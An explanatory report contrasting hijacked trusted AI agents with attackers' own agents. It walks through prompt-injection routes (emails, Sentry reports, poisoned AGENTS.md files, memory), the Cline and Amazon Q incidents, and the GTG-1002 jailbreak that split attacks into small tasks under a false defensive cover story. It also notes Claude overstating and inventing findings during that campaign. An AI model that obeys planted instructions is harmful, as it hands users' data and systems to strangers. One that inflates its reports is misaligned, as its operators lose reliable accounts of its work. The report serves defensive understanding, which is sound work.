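# Hijacked trusted agents and attackers' own agents as two threat models

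## Agents, access and threat models

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and credentials to carry out multi-step tasks. Companies deploy agents to answer email, write code, approve purchases and handle customer requests. Most of these jobs require access to company systems that are closed to outsiders.

An outside attacker can use agents against such a company in two ways. The attacker can steer an agent that the company itself deployed (a *hijacked agent*) and use whatever access it has. Or the attacker can set up and direct a separate agent (an *attacker-run agent*) to try to break in from outside. Both could run on the same model, but a hijacked agent starts inside the company and an attacker-run agent starts outside it, which largely determines what a defender can do about each.

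### What an agent consists of

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that "agent" has no settled definition. The Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, loosely describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or move money on its own. The software around it, the *harness*, manages its instructions and memory, passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents can do, describes how these parts interact. The developer writes a system prompt that sets out the agent's role, each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, and the model chooses during the task which tools to call and in what order. Nobody can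 therefore list in advance everything the agent will do, which makes it hard to write rules for the agent.

Tools either fetch information or act on the world. *Agent-Sentry* further divides the fetching tools by who controls the data they read. A tool that reads a company's own closed records is trusted, but one that reads incoming email is not, because anyone can write an email. Memory complicates this division. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, considers assistants that automatically store material from past conversations. If such an assistant reads a malicious message once, the content can enter its memory and influence its behavior many sessions later.

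The last part is the credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and lets its holder do whatever that identity is allowed to do. An agent's power over an organization comes mostly from its credentials. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several convenient but risky ways agents get them. People give an agent their own passwords, developers give it a long-lived key to an outside service, or someone installs it on a work computer under a local user account, where it can use that user's broad access and impersonate the user. NIST would prefer each agent to have its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it.

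### Authentication and authorization

An agent must pass two checks before it can use a system. Authentication establishes the agent's identity, and authorization establishes what it may do. When an agent requests a payroll file, for example, the payroll system first checks the agent's token and then applies a rule about who may read payroll files. The draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems for agents. It adds the problem of delegation, which is how a system should handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" a particular person.

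Identity and authorization checks can both be weaker than they look. NIST points out that a static key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that the ability to call a tool does not prove the right to use it in a given way. For example, a customer-service agent may have good reason to have a refund tool, but that does not settle whether it should send a particular refund to a particular account. The paper recommends that ordinary, predictable program code outside the model make that decision before any authority reaches the payment system.

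A hijacked agent can pass both authentication and authorization checks. For example, its token may be genuine and its role may allow a payment, even though the instruction to pay came from someone with no right to give it. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) adds the missing requirement that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The paper allows delegation, so a user who tells the agent to follow a recipe has authorized the steps in it, within that scope.

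An attacker's own agent normally starts with no permissions on the target system, so it has to find a flaw that bypasses the access checks or get a credential that satisfies them.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender containing hidden instructions. The user's email agent reads the message, collects sensitive mail from the inbox and forwards it to the attacker. The user didn't request this and may not notice it.

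The weakness arises because the user's request and the stranger's email reach the language model as one stream of text, and the model has no built-in line between data and instructions, as an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. He doubts that anyone will ever fully close the gap. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* tells designers to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. AI companies also acknowledge the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a letter to a NIST center, calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness".

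*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* also describes planted text that contains no explicit instruction but biases the agent's judgment and so changes its decision. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would find little in such text.

A *jailbreak* is input that a model's own user gives it to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, in which prompt injection is an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters inside the model. He writes that an attack is prompt injection only if the two kinds of text are joined.

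In the email example, the attacker deceives the user, who believes that the agent is still working for them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets around the restrictions of the developer, who meant the model to refuse. Any harm from a jailbreak usually falls on someone outside the conversation.

Sources differ in how they use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking". The Frontier Model Forum counts it as "direct" prompt injection when a user types in malicious content that overrides the system's instructions, and Willison objected in January 2024 that a NIST taxonomy had wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. His distinction is worth keeping because an attacker who hijacks a company's agent through its email is not the agent's user and needs prompt injection to control it. Someone who uses a commercial model directly for an attack needs a jailbreak if the model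 refuses to help.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what a defender is protecting and what the defender assumes about the attacker. It has five parts: the asset, the attacker, the attacker's starting access and abilities, the way in, and the attacker's goal.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* gives a clear example of the hijacked-agent threat model. The assets at risk can be reached through an agent that holds real authority, such as a payment key, a mailbox or a credential for the company's servers. The attacker can write text that the agent will read, but cannot alter the agent's code, tools or rules. That text may arrive in a web page, a support ticket, a product description or a message from another agent. The attacker wants the agent to make a tool call with details the attacker chooses, such as one that redirects a payout to a different account.

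An attacker running their own agent might have the same target asset and goal as one who hijacks a company's trusted agent, but starts with different access. With no agent inside the company to influence, the attacker can reach only what any outsider can, and must get in another way, such as through an unpatched server or an employee who gives up a password. A threat model that specifies only the asset and the goal ("someone steals the customer database using AI") therefore would not distinguish the two cases.

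Most published threat models of hijacking assume that the agent is built to serve its user but can be misled. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, call it "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not set out to violate the user's goals but may mistake malicious content for an instruction. They trust the user and distrust every outside provider of data or tools. *Trojan Hippo Bench* makes the same trust assumptions, with a trusted developer who builds the agent to act faithfully with the user's credentials.

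The papers seem to disagree on whether to trust the model. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, includes the model's weights among its trusted components and leaves tampering with them out of scope. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* puts the model outside the trust boundary. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the ways to attack agents, lists the weights as trusted but treats whatever the model writes as the output of an untrusted program.

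[Correction: delete the stray sentence "I think is not needed." at the end of the paragraph above.]

The disagreement is mostly about what "trust" means. One can trust a model in the sense of assuming that nobody has tampered with it, and still expect it to misread a hostile email.

The papers also assume attackers of different strengths, so a defense that works under one paper's assumptions may not work under another's. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) assumes an attacker with no prior knowledge of the agent's design or underlying model. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who has complete control over the external resources they administer and can insert text at any position in them.

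Calling an agent "honest" is also an assumption, since agents can do harm with no attacker involved. The label isn't useful for an attacker's own agent, which is dangerous because it faithfully does what its user wants.

### Telling the two cases apart

Four questions separate the cases: who deployed the agent, whose authority it uses, who directs it, and which parts the defender can change.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, gives a good example of hijacking. A company deploys an agent to manage purchase approvals and correspondence with vendors. To save trouble, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully written requests to make the agent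 change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays discovery.

For the other case, suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run without the developer's supervision. The criminal installs it on a rented server with tools for probing networks and directs it to look for a way into the same company.

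| Question | The purchasing agent | The criminal's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who deployed it? | The company | The criminal |
| Whose authority does it use? | The company's | None at the company, at the outset |
| Who directs it? | The attacker, while the company believes it does | The criminal |
| What can the defender change? | The agent's permissions, tools and harness, and the systems around it | Only the company's own systems |

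The purchasing case is a hijacking because its second and third answers differ. No single question is enough for every incident, because a criminal's agent that steals a key also starts to use the company's authority.

The fourth question matters most in practice. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same prompt injection may do little damage if the agent runs in a tight sandbox with few permissions, but could expose data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. A company can choose how much access to give its own agent, but it can't choose how an attacker's agent is set up.

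### How official and academic work draws the line

The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers risks that arise when someone has "benignly deployed" an agent, and distinguishes these from the risks of malicious actors using agents to carry out cyberattacks. The first group includes hijacking, but also accidents in which an agent misreads a harmless request. The brief adds that agents inside an organization can pose insider threats, a term it uses for harm through authorized access, whether or not anyone intended it.

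NIST makes a similar distinction in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), which uses the heading "Secure" for protecting an organization's own AI systems and "Thwart" for resisting attackers who use AI. A third heading, "Defend", covers the use of AI in defense. The identity project that Booth and colleagues propose concentrates on agents within enterprises and initially leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

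Both bodies of work treat the two sides as connected. Megas and colleagues expect that learning how attackers use AI will help organizations secure their own systems. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey organized around the same split, describes a cycle in which more capable agents strengthen both attack and defense, and each advance requires the agents themselves to be more secure.

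## Trusted agents taken over by outsiders

The weakness behind hijacked agents is older than language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a program that destroyed its own company's billing records because a user gave it a particular file name. The program had permission to write to the billing file, and it used that permission on behalf of a user who lacked it. Nobody had broken into the program or changed its code.

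### Hardy's compiler

The program was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory.

One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file. The operating system granted the request because the compiler had a license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

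Hardy argues that the compiler went wrong because it had authority from two sources and could not keep them separate. The user's authority covered whatever files the user could write to, and the license covered the compiler's home directory. The compiler should have opened the debugging file with the user's authority, so that the attempt would fail when the user named the billing file. But it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use.

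Each obvious fix had a problem. The compiler could not reject files in other directories, because users sometimes had good reason to send output there. It could have rejected the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Each new permission made some previously safe program unsafe, and people relied on programs that broke with each new restriction. The rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote it down.

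An AI agent can fail in the same way. Suppose a company's support agent reads tickets from the public and holds a credential for the customer database. A stranger who writes a ticket has no right to see the database. But if the ticket's text leads the agent to look up another customer's address and put it in the reply, the database receives a valid request from a program with permission to make it. Like Tymshare's operating system, the database checks which program sent the request, but not on whose behalf.

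Agents are also easier to misuse than Hardy's compiler was. The compiler always treated a file name as a file name, so a user could choose where the output went but could not give the compiler a different job. A language model can treat outside text as instructions, so a stranger can influence which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security company, predicts that agents will create confused deputies at "superhuman rates".

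An attacker could have relied on the compiler more than on an agent. The compiler would have repeated its mistake every time, whereas a model may follow a planted instruction once and ignore it the next time.

### Routes into an agent

The simplest way for an outsider to take over an agent is through the material it reads for its work. Coding agents can't avoid this risk, because their job requires reading other people's code. The AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organization, described how instructions placed in an outside codebase made Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run code the researchers chose. According to The Hacker News (2026), one injection worked unchanged on four models from the two companies. AI Now concludes that a model update cannot stop agents from confusing code with instructions.

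Planted text can also arrive through a tool that the company trusts. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack that Tenet Security disclosed in 2026. It used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. The researchers used a public Sentry credential to submit a fake bug report. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the error, the agent read the report and ran the researchers' code with the developer's privileges. The researchers did not need to breach the target or steal a password, because outsiders could write to the records that Sentry returned to the agent.

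An attacker can use a message to plant malicious content in an agent's memory that does damage only later, as in the attacks that *Trojan Hippo Bench* studies. By the time the agent acts, the original message may be gone, and the user may have no reason to connect it with the agent's behavior. A company that finds and deletes a malicious email also has to find whatever the agent saved to memory after reading it.

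Some attackers supply the tool itself. A plugin runs with whatever access the agent's owner gives it, and the model reads its description, so a malicious plugin can do harm by running its own code or by misleading the model. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

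Coding agents may also take instructions from a plain-text file in a software project, often named AGENTS.md, that tells them how to run the tests and which tools to use. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), an article on research at NVIDIA, describes what happens when an attacker alters this file through a compromised *dependency*, an outside package that the project needs. According to the article, the file is especially useful to attackers because the agent treats it as the developer's own words. The file stays in place until someone notices the change, and its instructions remain in force even when the harness summarizes a long conversation to save space. People expect to see such a file in a project, so they rarely review it closely.

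An attacker whose package can write files on a developer's machine is already running code there, but can still gain by hijacking the agent. The altered file can remain after the package is removed, and the agent may have credentials that the package lacks. Anyone who checks later will also see a coding agent doing what looks like a developer's work.

### A stranger's email and the "lethal trifecta"

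Suppose an employee connects an AI assistant to a work mailbox, with a token that lets it read, send and delete mail. A hijacking could go as follows:

1. A stranger sends the employee an email. It includes a request, addressed to the assistant, to forward password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them.
2. The employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail.
3. The harness uses the employee's token to fetch the new messages and gives them to the model together with the employee's request.
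4. The model treats the stranger's request as part of the task. It asks the harness to find the password-reset messages, forward them and delete the originals.
5. The mail server receives these commands with a valid token that permits all of them, and carries them out.

The employee may still get an accurate summary, but the stranger now has messages that could give access to the employee's other accounts, and the originals are gone from the mailbox.

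The stranger's request comes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The mail assistant has all three, because the mailbox is private, anyone can send messages to it, and the assistant can send mail.

The theft fails if any of the three is missing. An assistant that handles only a public newsletter has no secrets to leak. One that reads only the employee's own notes never receives the stranger's request, as long as the notes contain nothing copied from outside. If the assistant can't send anything, the model may still try to follow the request, but the data won't reach the stranger.

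That last condition is hard to meet because, as Willison points out, an agent can also pass data to an outsider by loading an image from a web address or by showing the user a link to click. Someone who removes the "send" button from a mail assistant may leave those channels open. People can also assemble the trifecta by accident when they combine tools from different suppliers, none of which is dangerous alone. Sometimes a single tool is enough, as in Willison's example of GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which could read public problem reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that exposed that code.

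The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent that can approve payments or delete files can do serious damage without access to private data or a way to send data out, if it reads something an attacker wrote. A company that never gives an agent all three parts of the trifecta has therefore protected its secrets from this kind of attack, but not necessarily its money or its servers.

### What the attacker gains and lacks

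A successful hijacking saves an attacker much of the usual work of a break-in. The agent already runs inside the company's network or on an employee's machine, and it has valid credentials, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or get past a login page. The agent's normal work may also include the actions the attacker wants, such as sending mail or installing packages, which makes a harmful action look routine. The Next Web reports that neither firewalls nor the software that monitors computers for intrusions detected the Sentry attack.

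An attacker who hijacks a trusted agent has a good deal less control than one who runs their own. The hijacked agent can do only what its tools and permissions allow, and the attacker often doesn't know what those are. The attacker usually can't watch the agent work either, so someone who sends a malicious email may never learn whether the agent ignored it, never read it, or tried to obey and hit an error. An attacker who runs their own agent can read the error message and try something else.

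The attacker also can't count on the model to comply. Willison notes that models don't do exactly the same thing every time. Success rates depend on the model, the wording and the task, and range from 100% in one researcher's tests to a few percent for instructions found on ordinary web pages.

### Harm in the wild: Cline

The clearest recorded case of harm outside a laboratory involves Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, to handle problem reports ("issues") filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by filing an issue. The harness copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on its host machine, so a stranger could write a title that made the agent install and run the stranger's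 code.

The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw and published it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He tested it on a copy of Cline's project, and the agent complied in every attempt.

The issue-handling agent had no key for publishing Cline's software, which, as Willison points out, limited the damage a prompt injection could do. But it shared a cache of temporary files with an automated job that published a new test version of Cline each night. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code. That job had publishing keys that also worked for Cline's regular releases.

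Khan reported all this to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. After getting no substantive reply, he disclosed the problem publicly on February 9. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) states that the company removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On February 17 someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. Cline took about eight hours to publish a corrected version and revoke the token.

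The 4,000 figure in the title of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) is a count of downloads, which *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* attributes to the security company StepSecurity. The number of affected machines could be lower, because some people may have downloaded the package more than once and automated systems may have downloaded it too. Microsoft did see a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

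Cline describes the added software as benign, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the rest of the package was identical to the previous release. No one has reported stolen data. Even so, thousands of downloads included an agent that users had not asked for and that had full system access. The attacker could have used the same token to distribute much more harmful software.

The evidence that the attacker got the token by hijacking the agent is strong but circumstantial. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly job failed several times in a way that suggested cache tampering. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test issues that a suspicious account had opened and closed by January 31. Khan also received an anonymous email on February 10 from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials. In a note that the AI Incident Database reproduces,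 he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. He calls the issue-handling agent the most obvious way in but does not claim to be certain.

If he is right, the test issues also show how an attacker can make up for the lack of feedback. Cline's project was public, so an outsider could file an issue, look for signs of what happened and try again.

Removing the agent did not undo the hijacking. The unauthorized release came eight days later, and whoever published it needed only the token.

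### Attempts without known harm

In July 2025, users of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, received an update that contained an attacker's code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the assistant's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in the next version. *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, found that the code would have given Amazon's command-line agent a prompt to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources.

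The attack failed because a syntax error prevented the code from successfully calling the agent, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. AWS found no changes to customers' systems. Nobody can tell from the incident whether the agent would have obeyed the instructions.

In the Amazon case, the planted code would have called the agent much as a user does, so little would have marked the prompt as foreign. The attack on the mail assistant instead relied on the model mistaking data for an instruction. Most published threat models of hijacking exclude attackers who can alter the agent's software. The Amazon attacker did alter it, so screening only incoming emails and web pages would not have helped.

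In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported the other, more recent attempt, saying it had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious package. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the attempt to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained the harmful instructions.

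Forever Security describes an attack that combines two features that are harmless separately. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and coding agents follow an instruction file in the folder where they start. Operating systems have long blocked unfamiliar programs from the internet until the user approves them, but they don't treat a text file as a program. The instruction file can therefore stay in Downloads until the user starts an agent there, perhaps to tidy up old files.

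The company demonstrated that a website could plant such a file, but it does not know how this one arrived. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), a security engineer's review of the report, stresses this gap and cites tests by the news site BleepingComputer. In those tests, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the demonstration file by default and showed a notification, while Brave prompted the user before saving it.

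Forever Security then tried the attacker's file on Codex in an isolated environment and reported that the attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. David notes that most of those tests used a harmless stand-in for the package and that the company ran the real one only once. He adds that the malware campaign behind the package targets Windows, although the planted instructions used a macOS feature. It is therefore unclear how much damage an unblocked installation would have done.

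The report's estimates of exposure also call for caution. Forever Security sells protection against these attacks and draws its figures from its own customers. It says about half of them run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but elsewhere it appears to say that half of companies have employees who use coding agents at all. Both can be true only if nearly every company with coding agents runs one in Downloads.

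### Researchers' demonstrations

Demonstrations are much more common than recorded attacks. By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 AI products in which researchers had shown that planted text could lead to stolen data. His list includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of the EchoLeak exploit. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) cites a paper whose title calls EchoLeak the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning that it works without any action by the victim. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also warns that an attacker may be able to influence a model without any direct input from the user.

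Such work proves that a product had a flaw, and often that an ordinary customer was exposed to it, but not that criminals used it. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the exploits on Willison's list, usually by closing the channel through which the data would have left. These fixes prevented the theft, but the models still tended to follow instructions in the material they read, which may be why similar exploits keep appearing in new products.

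Researchers also stop earlier than a criminal would. The Hacker News reports that AI Now's attack ended once the agent had run the planted code. The researchers did not try to gain further privileges or move to other machines, and there were no reports of anyone using the method in a real attack. Any further harm would have depended on what else the agent could reach.

### Planted instructions on the web

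Two large surveys have looked for planted instructions on public web pages. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), by Brunner, Liu and Pande, used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The team searched for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the initial matches came from articles and research about prompt injection, so the team used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each passage fitted the page around it, and people then reviewed the results.

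Many of the genuine cases were pranks, such as hidden text meant to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI tools to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI agents away. Google found only a few attempts to steal data. It also found some commands that would delete files on a reader's machine, but considered them unlikely to work. Most looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

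The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of cases, so the increase could be a handful of pages or many.

Khodayari and colleagues counted instructions planted in web pages. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases that suggest such instructions. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387.

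Very few of these were attempts at theft. The researchers sorted the instructions by apparent purpose, and some fell into more than one category:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions found |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Restrict the use of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
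| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Website operators had planted about 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Much of what the survey counted therefore reflects a dispute between publishers and the companies that collect their text. A publisher who tells a scraper to output nonsense is using prompt injection, but isn't trying to break into anyone's company. The rare attempts at theft that the survey found mostly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to customer data and internal systems.

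To test whether the instructions worked, the researchers chose 100 and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model saw every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models were the most vulnerable, following it in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Models complied less often when the format preserved the page's structure, which gave them clues that the text had been hidden from human readers.

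Some of that apparent resistance was due to errors. The input was too long for some models, so about a fifth of the runs with a page's full code and a quarter of those with the raw server response failed. In six runs, a model recognized the attack but still followed the instruction.

The 8% figure comes from models that were only summarizing a page, without tools or credentials, so it doesn't estimate how often attackers can hijack agents. The researchers did not measure whether the planted text would have changed an agent's later actions. The sample was also whatever people had put on their websites, much of it crude. A skilled attacker would write for a particular agent and test the wording beforehand, as Khan did with his copy of Cline's project.

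### Attacks that the surveys miss

Both surveys looked for planted text in places a web archive can reach. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so it can't show what strangers are sending to company mailboxes or support desks. A site can also show an instruction only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues list images, languages other than English and disguised wording as further gaps, and call their count a lower bound.

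The recorded attacks suggest how much this matters. The file Forever Security found was on a private computer and read like routine engineering advice. The attacker in the Amazon case put the prompt inside a software update. A count of planted text also can't show how many agents read it or what they did next.

More recent evidence of criminal use comes mainly from software development. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) describes a self-spreading program called Miasma that planted the same malicious installer in seven kinds of project settings, some of them for coding agents, including Claude Code and Gemini. These settings can start commands automatically when a developer opens a folder or installs a package. The surrounding software runs the command, so the attacker doesn't have to manipulate the model.

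Other attackers appear to be addressing the model directly. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) relays JFrog's report of 42 code repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files in late October 2026. Workloft, which runs its own coding agent with real credentials, responded by scanning every new or changed instruction file. Workloft does not say how many victims the campaign had.

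Google Cloud reports that scanners that look for the signatures of known malware often detect nothing in malicious instruction and settings files, because the files are valid and contain nothing recognizable as a virus. Google Cloud promotes its own AI-based scanner as the answer, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, these attacks are hard to count, because an instruction to install a package can look the same whether a developer or an attacker wrote it.

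## Agents that attackers run themselves

An attacker who cannot reach any of a company's agents can still run their own agent and attack from outside. A company gives its agents a model, a harness, machines to run on and credentials. The attacker has to supply the first three and find a way in without credentials.

### What an attacker has to assemble

The attackers whose tools researchers have examined mostly used commercial models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's Talos research group of prompts that hackers accidentally exposed online. Hackers of all skill levels used AI to write attack software and look for flaws, mostly with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. The sample probably overrepresents these models, because the logs in Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* come from machines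 running tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. The sample is less likely to include attackers who run open-weight models privately with a custom harness.

An attacker who wants to use a commercial model can open an account and lie about the purpose, or use someone else's access. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a thief can sell a stolen key, run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys.

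Criminals also resell access, sometimes dishonestly. One group that Anthropic identified sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic credentials.

The harness can be an ordinary coding agent. Claude Code can run commands and write programs, so an attacker may need to add very little. More ambitious groups write or download software that coordinates several agents. PentAGI and ARTEX are free frameworks for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were abusing ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026. The security company ZeroFox had seen no packaged kits like these for sale in the first half of the year, but attackers had little need to buy them when free ones were available.

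An attacker also needs servers to run the agent, receive stolen data and send instructions to compromised machines. The attacker can rent these or use ones that belong to an earlier victim.

Attackers who run their own agents usually break in by familiar means, such as an unpatched server, a stolen password or a deceptive email. Anthropic's report describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who began most of their intrusions with compromised credentials. One suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left in the code.

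### Degrees of autonomy

News coverage often calls these operations "autonomous", which can mean several things. The meanings differ partly in whether a person or the agent chooses the target, chooses the next step, and decides when to stop.

| Type of operation | Target | Next step | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Human | Human, with advice or code from the model | Human |
| AI-driven | Human | Mostly the agent, sometimes with human approval | Human, or the agent once it reaches the human's goal |
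| Fully autonomous | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 cover the first two types. Some attackers used Claude as an engineering assistant to write malware. Others had groups of agents break into several victims' systems in parallel, for hours or days, with little supervision. Even then, people stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

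Some jobs ran with nobody watching. A Chinese-speaking group used thirteen agents to collect public military and government material on a schedule, and a Russian espionage group used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens. But people set up both systems and decided what they were for.

A company can also describe the same campaign differently in different reports. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Code had made "both tactical and strategic decisions" in an extortion campaign, including which data to steal. Three months later the company wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop" in that campaign. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can supervise an agent closely and still accept most of its choices.

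More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found. Autonomy mainly makes an attack cheaper and faster, so attackers can target victims previously not worth the effort.

### GTG-1002: espionage with human approval

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attacks on roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

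The operators built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks for separate agents. A request to scan a server or test a password could look legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. They were Claude's users, so this was a jailbreak, although it also made the model act against its developer's wishes.

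| Stage | What the operators did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Named the targets and supplied the cover story | Very little |
| Mapping systems | Set the general direction | Listed services and possible weaknesses at several targets at once |
| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack | Found a flaw, wrote and tested code to exploit it, then used it |
| Spreading | Reviewed stolen credentials and authorized access to sensitive systems | Collected credentials and worked out what each one unlocked |
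| Taking data | Approved what to remove | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |
| Handing over | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams | Kept detailed records throughout |

In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Claude spent two to six hours removing data from a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes.

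Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases its account of Claude's independence on the pace and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. The percentage doesn't measure how much each part of the work mattered. For example, a person can choose a ministry as a target in a few seconds, but that choice determines the work that follows.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

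The tools were mostly standard, openly available security programs. The group's own engineering went into connecting them to Claude.

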